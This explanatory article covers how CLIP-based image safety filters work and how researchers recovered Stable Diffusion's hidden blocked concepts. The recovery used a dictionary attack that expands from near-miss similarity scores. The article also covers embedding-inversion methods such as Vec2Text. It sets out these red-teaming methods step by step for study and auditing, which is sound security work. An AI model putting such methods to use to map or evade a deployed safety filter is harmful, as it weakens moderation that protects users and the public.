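# Recovering blocked concepts from embedding-based image safety filters

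## How does an embedding-based image safety filter decide what to block?

An embedding-based image safety filter checks pictures for forbidden content. It converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows, and compares it with embeddings that the developers computed beforehand, one for each concept they want to block. If the picture's embedding is too close to any of these, the filter withholds the picture. Developers of image generators run the filter after the model has finished a picture and before the user sees it.

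The best-known case is Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI released it in August 2022 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The code of its safety filter was also public, but the developers published the forbidden concepts only as numbers, not as words. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the filter operates and then recovered the words.

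### Images and texts in one space

The embeddings come from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two neural networks, called encoders, one for images and one for text. Both output a list of numbers of the same length, which is 768 in the version that Stable Diffusion's filter uses. The list can be treated as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions, and the arrow's direction carries the meaning. The individual numbers have no plain meaning on their own.

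Cosine similarity measures how far two such arrows agree. For embeddings *u* and *v* it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the lengths of the arrows, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0.

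The image and text encoders are separate networks, so they must be trained together to place a photograph of a dog near the word "dog". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI's researchers did this. They collected 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet and fed them to the encoders in batches of 32,768 pairs. Using only cosine similarity, the model had to pick out each image's text from all the texts in the batch, and each text's image from all the images. Training adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched pairs.

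After training, a text embedding can serve as a detector for whatever the text describes. To sort pictures into cats and dogs, one encodes the picture and a caption for each animal, then picks the caption more similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled pictures of cats or dogs. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. The text encoder supplies the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are the same for every picture, so a developer can compute them once, save them and leave the text encoder out of the finished product. A filter built this way runs with an image encoder and a few saved vectors, and need not contain the words themselves.

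The wording of a blocked concept matters because CLIP was trained mostly on sentences and rarely on single words. OpenAI's researchers found that the template "A photo of a {label}" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3% over the bare label. A bare word can also be ambiguous. For example, "boxer" may mean a breed of dog or an athlete, and the encoder has no context to distinguish them. Most of the blocked concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter turned out to be single words.

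A filter also differs from zero-shot classification in that it needs thresholds. Zero-shot classification assigns a picture to whichever caption fits best. Stable Diffusion's filter has no caption for "harmless" that could fit best, so each forbidden concept needs its own threshold for how similar a picture must be to get blocked.

### Stable Diffusion's filter, step by step

The filter runs through the same steps for every image:

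1. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the user's prompt. The filter works on the image alone and makes no use of the prompt.
2. A preprocessing step adjusts the pixel values to match the images on which CLIP trained. CLIP's image encoder, in the version called ViT-L/14, then turns the image into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. The code computes the similarity between this embedding and three special-care vectors, which stand for depictions of children, and compares each result with that vector's threshold.
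4. The code computes the similarity between the embedding and 17 further stored vectors, one for each blocked concept, and again compares each result with its own threshold.
5. If the image exceeds the threshold for any of the 17, the code replaces it with a black image of the same size.

Of the 17 thresholds in the list that Rando and colleagues published, nine are 0.19, five are 0.21, and the other three are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. The design came without documentation, and the thresholds look manually tuned. A comment in Bumblebee's *safety checker*, a reimplementation of the filter for the programming language Elixir, describes them as "hand-engineered".

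The filter checks each concept separately and blocks an image if its similarity to any one of them exceeds that concept's threshold, even by 0.001. An image that falls just short of all 17 thresholds passes, because the code does not add or average the similarities. Geometrically, each stored vector has a cone around it, and the filter blocks any image whose embedding falls inside at least one cone.

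A match with a special-care vector blocks nothing by itself, since a filter that blocked every picture of a child would be of little use. It makes the other 17 tests stricter. The score for blocked concept *i* is

$$s_i = \cos(v, c_i) - t_i + a$$

where *v* is the embedding of the image, *c<sub>i</sub>* the stored vector, *t<sub>i</sub>* its threshold and *a* the adjustment. The adjustment is normally 0. It becomes 0.01 if the image exceeds the threshold of any special-care vector (0.19, 0.20 or 0.22, depending on the vector). The filter blocks the image if any *s<sub>i</sub>* is above zero. Adding 0.01 to the scores has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01.

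Take a blocked concept with a threshold of 0.19:

| Similarity to the concept | Special-care match | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | no | 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005 | passes |
| 0.185 | yes | 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = +0.005 | blocked |
| 0.175 | yes | 0.175 − 0.19 + 0.01 = −0.005 | passes |

The adjustment thus changes the outcome only for images that score just below a threshold. The code also rounds each score to three decimal places before checking whether it is positive, so an excess of less than 0.0005 counts as zero.

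Some published descriptions of this rule are unreliable. Rando and colleagues correctly state in their main text that a special-care match lowers the thresholds, but the pseudocode in their Appendix C appears to reverse the adjustment. It sets the value to 0 when an image matches a special-care vector and to 0.01 when it does not, which would make the filter more lenient towards images of children. The code does the opposite, as can be seen in the passage Boykis (2022) reprints in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, and Bumblebee follows the code. In *UnsafeBench*, a comparison of image safety classifiers, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) simplify the rule by counting 20 sensitive concepts and writing that closeness to any of them leads to a block, which is true of only 17.

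The function that compares embeddings is misleadingly named "cosine_distance". It scales both vectors to length 1 and takes their dot product, which gives cosine similarity, so a high value means a match. A distance should be small when two things are alike, so an auditor who relied on the name would read every comparison backwards. Bumblebee uses the correct name.

Developers can make the filter stricter for all images by raising the starting value of the adjustment, though according to a comment in the code, this also blocks more harmless images. When an image matches a special-care concept, the code sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to the existing value. If a developer raised the starting value to 0.03, the filter would apply 0.03 to ordinary images but only 0.01 to those that match a depiction of a child, so the images that call for the most caution would get the weaker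 check.

The code calculates a score for every concept, but it returns to users only the images and a yes or no for each, with a general warning that it may have detected not-safe-for-work content. Boykis got a black square for a prompt about dolphins and could not tell which concept vector the image had matched.

### Why a similarity of 0.19 counts as a match

CLIP similarities between an image and a text are rarely much higher than the threshold of 0.19, which corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, even though the scale ends at 1. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced a measure of how well a caption fits a picture, reports no negative similarities in any of the four collections it examined. The values generally ran from roughly zero to roughly 0.4, according to a footnote quoted in *Faster Diffusion* (2023). *CLIPScore* multiplies them by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to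 1. In *Faster Diffusion*, generated images reach about 0.3 against their own prompts before that multiplication. The *CLIPScore* measurements come from ViT-B/32, a smaller encoder than the ViT-L/14 in Stable Diffusion's filter, and its authors expected that ViT-L/14 might behave differently. The range is therefore a rough guide to the filter's thresholds and cannot be used to calibrate them.

The values are low because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encoded 5,000 photographs and their captions and found this separation, which they named the modality gap. The centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. Embeddings within each region were close together, whatever their subjects. The average similarity was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts.

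From these figures one can estimate how similar an image and a text are when nothing connects them. Call the centre of the images *m* and the centre of the texts *n*. The average similarity between an image and a text is *m · n*, the average among images is close to |*m*|², and the average among texts is close to |*n*|². The squared distance between the centres is

$$|m-n|^2 = |m|^2 + |n|^2 - 2\,m \cdot n$$

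With the measured values this becomes 0.67 = 0.47 + 0.51 − 2 *m · n*, so *m · n* is about 0.15. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both measurements describe the same embeddings, and Liang and colleagues used 512-dimensional embeddings while the filter's have 768 dimensions. If the estimate is close to right for the filter, a picture unrelated to a blocked concept already scores around 0.15, and the thresholds are only 0.03 to 0.07 higher. An adjustment of 0.01 would then change that margin by between a seventh and a third.

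CLIP's training explains why such a compressed scale does no harm to the model. The training objective turns the similarities in a batch into probabilities. For image *i*, with similarity *s<sub>ij</sub>* to text *j*, the probability of the correct text is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The temperature *τ* controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. In CLIP it ends up at 0.01, so the formula multiplies every similarity by 100 before comparing them. If the correct text has a similarity of 0.30 and each of the 32,767 wrong ones has 0.15, the correct text still gets a probability of 99%. Adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the probabilities, because it cancels out of the fraction. Training therefore raises the similarity of true pairs relative to false ones without setting the absolute level, which a fixed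 threshold depends on.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attributed it to the starting conditions. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, two encoders produce two different cones, and training then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) argues instead that the gap comes from the training method itself and has nothing to do with the difference between pictures and words. Mager, Nassar and Hansen tested this directly in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained both on the same type of data, handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once. This is strong evidence that a gap can form even when the embeddings don't start out separated, although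 the model was very small. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other causes proposed in the literature, including insufficient training and an imbalance of information in the training data.

Whoever is right, a threshold of 0.19 applies only to one particular pair of encoders. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows the gap in OpenAI's CLIP, in a CLIP model from the organisation LAION and in FLAVA, another model that embeds images and texts together. Its size can change with the training, however, and Mager and colleagues shrank it with a modified objective. A developer who moves to another CLIP model therefore has to recompute the stored vectors and set new thresholds. The 0.19 threshold is also useless for comparing two texts or two images, since the similarity between two unrelated texts would usually exceed it.

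### Trained classifiers and learned prompts

Other filters start from the same CLIP embeddings but separate safe from unsafe images differently. LAION, which compiled the images used to train Stable Diffusion, has a detector for sexual content (Schuhmann, 2022). The detector is a classifier head, a small neural network that takes the 768 numbers of an image embedding and returns a score between 0 and 1. It learned from examples which regions of the embedding space hold unsafe images, so it uses no list of concepts, and these regions can have shapes that cones around 17 directions could not match. It also uses no text embeddings, so the modality gap does not affect it.

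The drawback of a trained classifier is that it depends on its training data. Schuhmann notes that the LAION detector's training set includes labels nobody had checked by hand, so he used a separate, manually annotated set for testing. Someone can add a concept to Stable Diffusion's filter in minutes by encoding a phrase and choosing a threshold, but adding one to the LAION detector requires collecting examples and retraining. A few hundred examples are sometimes enough. Qu and colleagues also tested a classifier with five heads, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, which its developers had trained on 800 labelled pictures. Their overview of these tools lists no training method or training data for the Stable Diffusion filter.

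Q16 falls between the two designs. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it to help the makers of image datasets find offensive material, and named it after the question on that subject in a standard questionnaire. They first used CLIP to encode two sentences, one saying that the image is about something positive and the other that it is about something negative. Unadjusted, the two embeddings did about as well as older image models that the researchers had trained for the task. The researchers then adjusted the embeddings step by step until they separated a set of labelled images as well as possible, while keeping both CLIP encoders fixed.

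The labelled images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. With the best encoder, the tuned vectors classified 96.3% of held-out pictures correctly, and 60 training images were enough to pass 90%. The researchers left out pictures with middling ratings, so these figures apply only to clearly good and clearly bad pictures from one database. They also caution that the result may mostly reflect the raters' moral views.

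Q16 compares the image with both vectors and assigns it to the closer one, so it needs no threshold like 0.19. As in CLIP's own training, anything that raises or lowers both similarities equally cancels out. The vectors stored in Stable Diffusion's filter are exactly what CLIP's text encoder outputs for certain words. Q16's vectors began as embeddings of sentences, but tuning on labelled images changed them, so they may no longer match the embedding of any sentence.

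## How were the blocked concepts recovered from Stable Diffusion's filter?

Because the filter stores the unaltered outputs of a public text encoder, anyone can test a guess at the hidden words by encoding it and checking whether the resulting 768 numbers match a stored set. Rando and colleagues did this for thousands of words and published the result on 3 October 2022. They recovered 17 of the filter's 20 concepts exactly and came close on the other three.

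The filter's developers had hoped to make recovering the concepts harder. The filter's code is part of Diffusers, a software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed a description of the filter, which a colleague accepted. It says that the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". A user commenting on the proposal asked for "at least broad hints" of what the filter detects besides nudity, but nobody answered in the thread.

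### Guessing a password from its hash

Rando and colleagues compared the stored vectors to password hashes. A hash function turns an input into a fixed-length string that nobody can practically turn back into the input. Their method against the filter comes from attacks on passwords, and they credit it to Morris and Thompson (1979), whose *Password Security* describes how the Unix operating system protected its users' passwords.

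Unix encrypted each new password and saved only the encrypted form. When a user logged in, it encrypted what the user typed and compared the result with the saved entry. Someone who stole the password file therefore got no passwords. Morris and Thompson report that people had tried for more than five years to reverse the encryption, with little success.

If the encryption program is public, an attacker can avoid that problem with a dictionary attack, which means encrypting a list of likely passwords and looking for the results in the stolen file. On the computer that Morris and Thompson used, one guess took about 1.25 milliseconds, so a dictionary of 250,000 words took about five minutes. The dictionary search alone found about a third of the 3,289 passwords they tested, all of which users had chosen freely. Also trying short strings of characters brought the total to 86%. Testing a guess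 against the whole file took hardly longer than testing it against one entry, because encryption was the slow step and each guess had to be encrypted only once.

The attack's difficulty depends on how many inputs are plausible, however long or complicated the stored values look. Morris and Thompson describe a site that issued users random passwords of eight letters and digits. Trying every such string would have taken 112 years, but the program that generated the passwords had only a limited number of starting values. Someone who knew this tried them all and found every password in about a minute.

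The same reasoning applies to the filter. Each list of 768 decimal numbers came from a short English phrase for something that developers might want to block. There are not many such phrases, so the list is easier to guess than it looks. Rando and colleagues argue that this would make the concepts easy to recover even if CLIP were a proper cryptographic hash.

A random password protects a user from a dictionary attack, but a filter's developers can't use a random string because its embedding would be useless for detection. They need a phrase that CLIP learned to associate with pictures, which in practice means ordinary words that appear in captions.

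The technical defences against dictionary attacks don't carry over to image filters either. Unix began to add a random number, called a salt, to each password before encrypting it. With 4,096 possible salts, testing one guess against a large collection of passwords took up to 4,096 times as much work, and preparing an encrypted dictionary in advance became impractical. Salting works because a login check only tests whether two inputs are identical, so the encryption doesn't have to preserve any similarity between them. An image filter has to measure how close a picture is to a concept. Adding random characters to the phrase that describes the concept would shift its embedding, and the filter would compare pictures with the wrong direction.

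### Why a near guess helps

CLIP embeddings are easier to attack than hashes because a wrong guess can still help the attacker. A good hash function turns two passwords that differ by one letter into unrelated strings, so an attacker whose guess is one letter off learns only that it failed. CLIP places texts with similar meanings close together, so a nearly correct guess has a high similarity to the stored vector, and the attacker can try similar texts next.

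This matters most for phrases of more than one word. A list of 10,000 words gives 100 million ordered pairs. Rando and colleagues took about a minute to test at least 10,000 words, so testing all the pairs at that speed would take up to a week. The similarities make most of that work unnecessary, because each word of a hidden two-word phrase will often be among the best matches in the first search. Combining only the ten best words leaves at most 100 pairs to try.

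Developers can't remove this weakness without damaging the filter. The filter recognises a forbidden picture because related things have similar embeddings, and the same property makes a guess score highly when it is related to a blocked concept.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a filter blocks two harmless concepts and uses vectors with three dimensions instead of 768. Its files contain the vectors (8, 4, 1) and (4, 4, 7), but not the words they stand for. The encoder is public, so we can run any text through it. Every vector in this example has length 9, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by 81.

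In the first round we encode a short dictionary of single words and compare each result with both stored vectors:

| Candidate | Embedding | Similarity to (8, 4, 1) | Similarity to (4, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | (8, 4, 1) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| garden | (4, 8, 1) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| black | (1, 8, 4) | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| cat | (4, 7, 4) | 0.79 | 0.89 |

For "cat" and the second stored vector, for example, the calculation is (4 × 4 + 7 × 4 + 4 × 7) / 81 = 72 / 81 = 0.89.

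The first stored vector has an exact match, so its concept is "boat". None of the words reaches 1 for the second vector, but "cat" and "black" come closest. We therefore try phrases built from them:

| Candidate | Embedding | Similarity to (4, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| black cat | (1, 4, 8) | 0.94 |
| black kitten | (4, 4, 7) | 1.00 |

"Black cat" scores 0.94, higher than either word alone, so the guess is closer but still wrong. Replacing "cat" with related words leads to "black kitten", which matches exactly. If the filter had stored hashes, "cat", "black" and "black cat" would all have failed in the same way, with no sign that we were close.

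In this example, someone who stopped before thinking of "kitten" would report that the filter blocks black cats, when its developers had written down something narrower.

### The search on the real filter

A dictionary attack needs the same encoder that produced the stored vectors, because another model would map the same word to a different vector. The filter had no documentation at the time, so Rando and colleagues identified the encoder from unmerged code, which is code that a programmer has proposed for a project but its maintainers have not yet accepted. The encoder was OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The length of the filter's vectors also rules out the smaller ViT-B/32. In the code for LAION's detector, Schuhmann sets the length at 768 for ViT-L/14 and 512 for ViT-B/32. Length alone doesn't identify a model, however, because different models can produce vectors of the same length.

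CompVis, the research group that published the filter on Hugging Face, names this encoder in its later *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. Several other entries in the card, including the one for the developers, still read "More information needed".

For candidates, the researchers joined five public word lists:

- the 10,000 most common English words
- a list of obscene words from the picture agency Shutterstock
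- a second list of offensive words, from Carnegie Mellon University
- names of body parts
- the names of all communities on the discussion site Reddit with more than 50,000 users

The choice was based on a guess about what the developers would have written. Morris and Thompson gave similar advice about guessing passwords, for which lists of first names, street names and licence plates worked well. The filter's warning about not-safe-for-work content suggested trying sexual vocabulary, and the Reddit names probably helped with internet slang that ordinary dictionaries leave out.

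The search itself was short:

1. The researchers ran every candidate through CLIP's text encoder.
2. They computed the cosine similarity between each candidate and each stored vector.
3. If a candidate had a similarity of 1 to a stored vector, they had found that concept.
4. If a stored vector had no exact match, they recorded the ten single words closest to it.
5. They used those words to guess longer phrases by hand, then encoded the phrases and tested them in the same way.

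The automatic part took about a minute on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processor, which the researchers say one could rent for less than a dollar. This does not include finding the right encoder or guessing phrases by hand, which probably took most of the effort but required no special equipment or access.

### What the search found

The search matched 15 of the 17 blocked concepts exactly. For the other two, the best guesses had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 to the stored vectors. Two of the three special-care concepts also matched exactly, and the best guess for the third had a similarity of 0.94.

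An exact match is strong evidence that the guessed text is the blocked concept, because the encoder always produces the same numbers for the same text, and a different text is very unlikely to match all 768 numbers in a stored vector. The matches also confirm that the researchers had the right encoder, since even the correct words would not have produced a similarity of 1 with a different one.

All three failures were two-word phrases, where the method relied on human guesswork. Thirteen of the 17 blocked concepts are single words, and the search found all of them. The other four blocked concepts and all three special-care concepts have two words each, and the researchers got four of these seven exactly right. They report that they could guess some phrases because the individual words already scored highly.

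The 17 blocked concepts all concern nudity and sex. Six name body parts, four are words for sex or pornography, and four are labels for adult material, such as "nsfw". The last three describe nudity, such as "nude", and one of these concerns a child. The special-care concepts are all phrases for a young child or a girl.

The labels are an odd choice for a filter that processes only images. Unlike "nude", which describes something visible, "nsfw" describes how someone has classified the picture. Its embedding therefore reflects whatever kinds of pictures people online used the term for, which makes it harder to predict what such a concept will match.

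The list contains nothing about violence. A bias towards sexual vocabulary in the researchers' word lists can't explain this, because the search accounted for all 20 of the filter's stored vectors, either exactly or with a close guess. A vector for a violent concept would have had no good match among the sexual terms, and a skewed word list can't make a vector match the wrong word exactly.

The recovered concepts were all sexual, which answered the user who had asked what the filter detects besides nudity. Boykis, who had worked on content moderation, called the recovery "really impressive work". She added that moderation word lists can be "miles long", and expected the 17 concepts to be the start of a much longer list.

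### A plain list in another repository

After the paper came out, someone told the researchers that the concepts were already online in plain text, in a settings file in the repository of LAION's detector for sexual content. The researchers had looked at the file by 11 October 2022, eight days after they published.

Someone looking for the filter's concepts had little reason to search LAION's repository. LAION's detector doesn't use a list of concepts, and Schuhmann's introduction to the repository describes only the detector. The settings file is also easy to overlook. In abhishek-kumar's copy of *CLIP-based-NSFW-Detector*, it is 482 bytes, in a folder with model files of up to 22 megabytes. Rando and colleagues found no document that linked the file to Stable Diffusion. The developers of Diffusers had not pointed to LAION's list when a user asked which concepts the filter contained.

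The researchers attribute the confusion to a new and fragmented field, in which several organisations had each contributed part of the system, and they don't accuse anyone of concealing the file. The list had been public all along, but people had to know where to look to find it.

The file confirmed that the attack had worked and supplied the three phrases that the researchers had not guessed. Anyone can check those phrases without relying on the file by encoding each one and testing whether its similarity to the stored vector is 1.

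LAION's file lists five special-care concepts, but Stable Diffusion's filter uses only three. Rando and colleagues could not explain the difference. The developers may have dropped two concepts before release, or LAION may have added two for another purpose. The file is therefore good evidence for the wording of the concepts but weaker evidence for which of them a product uses. Confirming that requires checking the vectors that ship with the filter.

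Other programmers soon used the list to interpret the filter's results. The filter's code identifies a matching concept only by its number, so users can't easily tell why a picture was blocked. woctezuma's *stable diffusion safety checker*, a tool that runs the filter on a folder of pictures, saves these numbers and refers users to a LAION page to look up what they mean.

### What a near match leaves open

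With the true phrases known, one can see how wrong the three close guesses were:

| Similarity of the guess | How it differed from the true phrase | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | left out an adjective before the noun | small |
| 0.94 | used a near-synonym of the adjective | almost none |
| 0.93 | named a person in general where the true phrase named a child | large |

One of the 17 blocked concepts refers to a child, and the filter blocks any image that matches it, regardless of the other tests. With the wrong guess at 0.93 in the list, the filter appears to deal with children only through the special-care concepts, which block nothing by themselves. An auditor who relied on that guess would have told a regulator that the filter had no rule for blocking images that match a child-related concept.

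The guess at 0.94 was harmless and the guess at 0.93 was seriously wrong, so no cut-off score could reliably separate good guesses from bad ones. Cosine similarity reduces all the differences between two phrases to one number. Two phrases that share a word and a subject will score highly even if the remaining word decides whom the rule covers. Unrelated texts also scored fairly high, about 0.5 in measurements by Liang and colleagues. The score of 0.93 was far enough above that to establish that the concept concerned nudity, but it could not establish the age of the person.

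A near match can sometimes be shown to be wrong. The guess that scored 0.95 was a single word that had already matched another stored vector exactly. The same text can't produce two different embeddings, so the word had to be incomplete, whatever its score. Rando and colleagues marked all three phrases as best guesses rather than recovered concepts. Their broader finding, that the filter covers only sexual content, did not depend on the exact wording.

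A near match is also a poor substitute for the stored vector when testing images. A similarity of 0.93 puts the guessed phrase about 22 degrees from the stored vector. An image exactly at a threshold of 0.19 is about 79 degrees from the stored vector, so it could be anywhere from 57 to 101 degrees from the guessed phrase, which corresponds to a similarity between 0.54 and −0.18. Real images are unlikely to reach these extremes, but a difference of 0.01 can change the filter's decision. An auditor who wants to know whether the filter blocks a certain image should therefore run the filter itself, which doesn't require knowing the blocked words.

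An auditor needs the exact words to find out what the developers intended to block, so an auditor with a near match should replace each word in turn, especially words for age, sex or number, until a phrase scores 1. If none does, a report should list the concept as unknown, along with the closest phrase and its score. An exact match identifies the wording, but the pictures the filter blocks depend on what CLIP learned to associate with it.

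## When can text be recovered from an embedding, and when not?

To recover a text from its embedding, someone needs the embedding, a way to run guesses through the encoder that produced it, and a text predictable enough to guess. Stable Diffusion's filter met these conditions because its vectors and encoder were public and each of its concepts was one or two ordinary words. Researchers have since tested this kind of recovery, called embedding inversion, on longer texts, on other encoders and without word lists.

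### How many phrases there are to try

Testing all 100 million ordered pairs from a list of 10,000 words would take about a week. Each further word multiplies the number of possible phrases by 10,000, so testing every phrase of three or more words is infeasible.

Similarity scores keep even longer phrases within reach. One can test all the single words, keep the ten that score highest, and try adding every word on the list to each of them. That takes 10,000 + 10 × 10,000 = 110,000 tests. One then keeps the ten best pairs and extends them to triples in the same way. The times below assume 10,000 tests a minute, roughly the speed of the search on Stable Diffusion's filter:

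| Words in the phrase | Possible phrases | Time to test all | Tests when keeping the ten best | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 minute | 10,000 | 1 minute |
| 2 | 100 million | 7 days | 110,000 | 11 minutes |
| 3 | 1 trillion | 190 years | 210,000 | 21 minutes |
| 4 | 10,000 trillion | 1.9 million years | 310,000 | 31 minutes |

The shortcut fails when the right phrase begins with a word that scores badly on its own. For example, the embedding of "hot dog" may be much closer to "sausage" than to "hot", so "hot" could drop out in the first round. Keeping more than ten candidates reduces this risk but requires more tests.

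The predictability of ordinary language narrows the search further. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) point out in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* that only a few words are likely to follow any given beginning. After "black", for example, "cat" is a more sensible guess than "although". An attacker with a language model can generate the likely continuations, so they don't need a word list.

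### Guessing with a language model

The best-known method of this kind is Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, developed to show that databases of embeddings are not private. (This is a different Morris from the one who studied Unix passwords.) It works as follows:

1. A language model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, turns the target embedding into a first guess.
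2. The encoder converts the guess into an embedding.
3. A second language model receives the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a corrected text.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the experiments.

The researchers tested the program on Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and encoded with GTR, an openly available model for text search. The program's first guess never matched the passage exactly. After 50 corrections, it recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, or 92.0% when it carried several candidates forward at each step instead of only the best one.

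Re-encoding the guesses greatly improves exact recovery. In a separate comparison, a version trained to correct its guesses without using their embeddings recovered 4.2% of the passages exactly, while the version that used those embeddings recovered 52.0%.

A wrong text can have an embedding very close to the target's. In one example from Morris and colleagues, the target was a sentence about a German glass artist. The second guess had a similarity of 0.99 to the target, but it put his birthday a week too early and misspelled his birthplace. The third, also at 0.99, was missing only a comma. The fourth was exact and scored 1. Morris and colleagues treat a score of 1 as proof that the original text has been recovered, and they found no sign of different texts sharing an embedding in their experiments.

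The 92% figure comes from the most favourable conditions, with short passages similar to the training texts and the most thorough search. With OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-ada-002, the same search recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens. The researchers trained a separate version of Vec2Text for the longer passages, so length may not explain the whole drop. On clinical notes, which differ from the training texts, Vec2Text with GTR recovered only 26% exactly. It still recovered 89% of patients' full names, so the most sensitive part of a text can be recovered even when the whole text cannot.

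Vec2Text also has to be trained anew for each encoder. For GTR, training used five million passages, and the slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues' method, ZSInvert, avoids this step. A general-purpose language model writes up to 30 texts in parallel, one token at a time. At each step it proposes the 30 most likely next tokens for each text, and the program keeps the 30 results whose embeddings are closest to the target. The program therefore tests at most 900 candidates per token, or about 29,000 for a text of 32 tokens. The language model then writes sentences similar to the best result, and the program selects among those in the same way. Finally, a correction model tries to reconstruct the original from these attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model once, on attempts to invert a single encoder, and it also improved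 the results for three others.

ZSInvert recovers meaning better than wording. For instance, it reconstructed a passage about the cost of removing a tree in different words but with the right height and price. On web passages, its F1 score was between 50 and 60 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the original's tokens that appear in the reconstruction with the share of the reconstruction's tokens that appear in the original. Inverting one passage took about 90 seconds on one graphics processor.

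A result like this would reveal the subject of an image filter's blocked concept but could easily miss a word that determines whom the concept covers. An attacker could still use it to pick good candidates for a dictionary attack, which can then confirm the exact phrase. If the filter's concepts are single words, these methods would have little advantage over trying a word list.

Adding random noise to the embeddings hinders some of these methods more than others. Morris and colleagues found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number made Vec2Text's reconstructions much worse while barely affecting search quality. But they had trained Vec2Text on clean embeddings, and ZSInvert performed about as well at that noise level as without noise. Noise ten times as strong reduced ZSInvert's scores but also made the embeddings useless for search.

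The weaker noise would add a random vector of length 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28 to an embedding of 768 numbers and length 1. In a dictionary attack, the true phrase would then score about 1/√(1 + 0.28²) ≈ 0.96 instead of 1. It would probably still beat every other candidate, but only someone who knew how much noise the developer had added could take 0.96 as confirmation.

### Predictable texts are easier to recover

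Passwords show the effect of predictability because they are short and vary widely in how easy they are to guess. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which repeated and extended the work on Vec2Text, tested the method on 1,000 passwords at each of three difficulty levels. One model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Blocked concepts are ordinary words, so they are closer to the easy passwords than to the hard ones.

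The same pattern appears in newer commercial encoders. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and for Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR for comparison. They used five kinds of English text, with 800 examples of each, and kept every example between 60 and 80 characters long. The percentages of texts recovered were:

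| Kind of text | GTR | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| The general instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of computer code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

These figures count a text as recovered even if its capital letters or surrounding spaces are wrong. The health-related instructions may have been recovered most often because many follow the same pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of an illness. Paraphrasing the general instructions lowered recovery for all three encoders, although the paraphrases were meant to keep the same meaning. Both results fit the idea that familiar wording helps recovery, but Elaasar and Lopes did not isolate the cause.

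They also didn't test Vec2Text without a useful embedding. Some of the recovered instructions may therefore depend more on the patterns the language model learned from common text than on the embedding. They trained each model only once and give no margins of error, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Vec2Text recovered 92% of texts from GTR embeddings in 2023, but no more than 14.8% in Elaasar and Lopes's tests. They allowed five corrections instead of 50, carried one candidate forward instead of several, and used different texts. They warn that the two figures are not a matched comparison. A low recovery rate is weak evidence that an encoder is safe, because an attacker who allows more corrections and keeps more candidates may recover much more.

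### How much CLIP's text embeddings reveal

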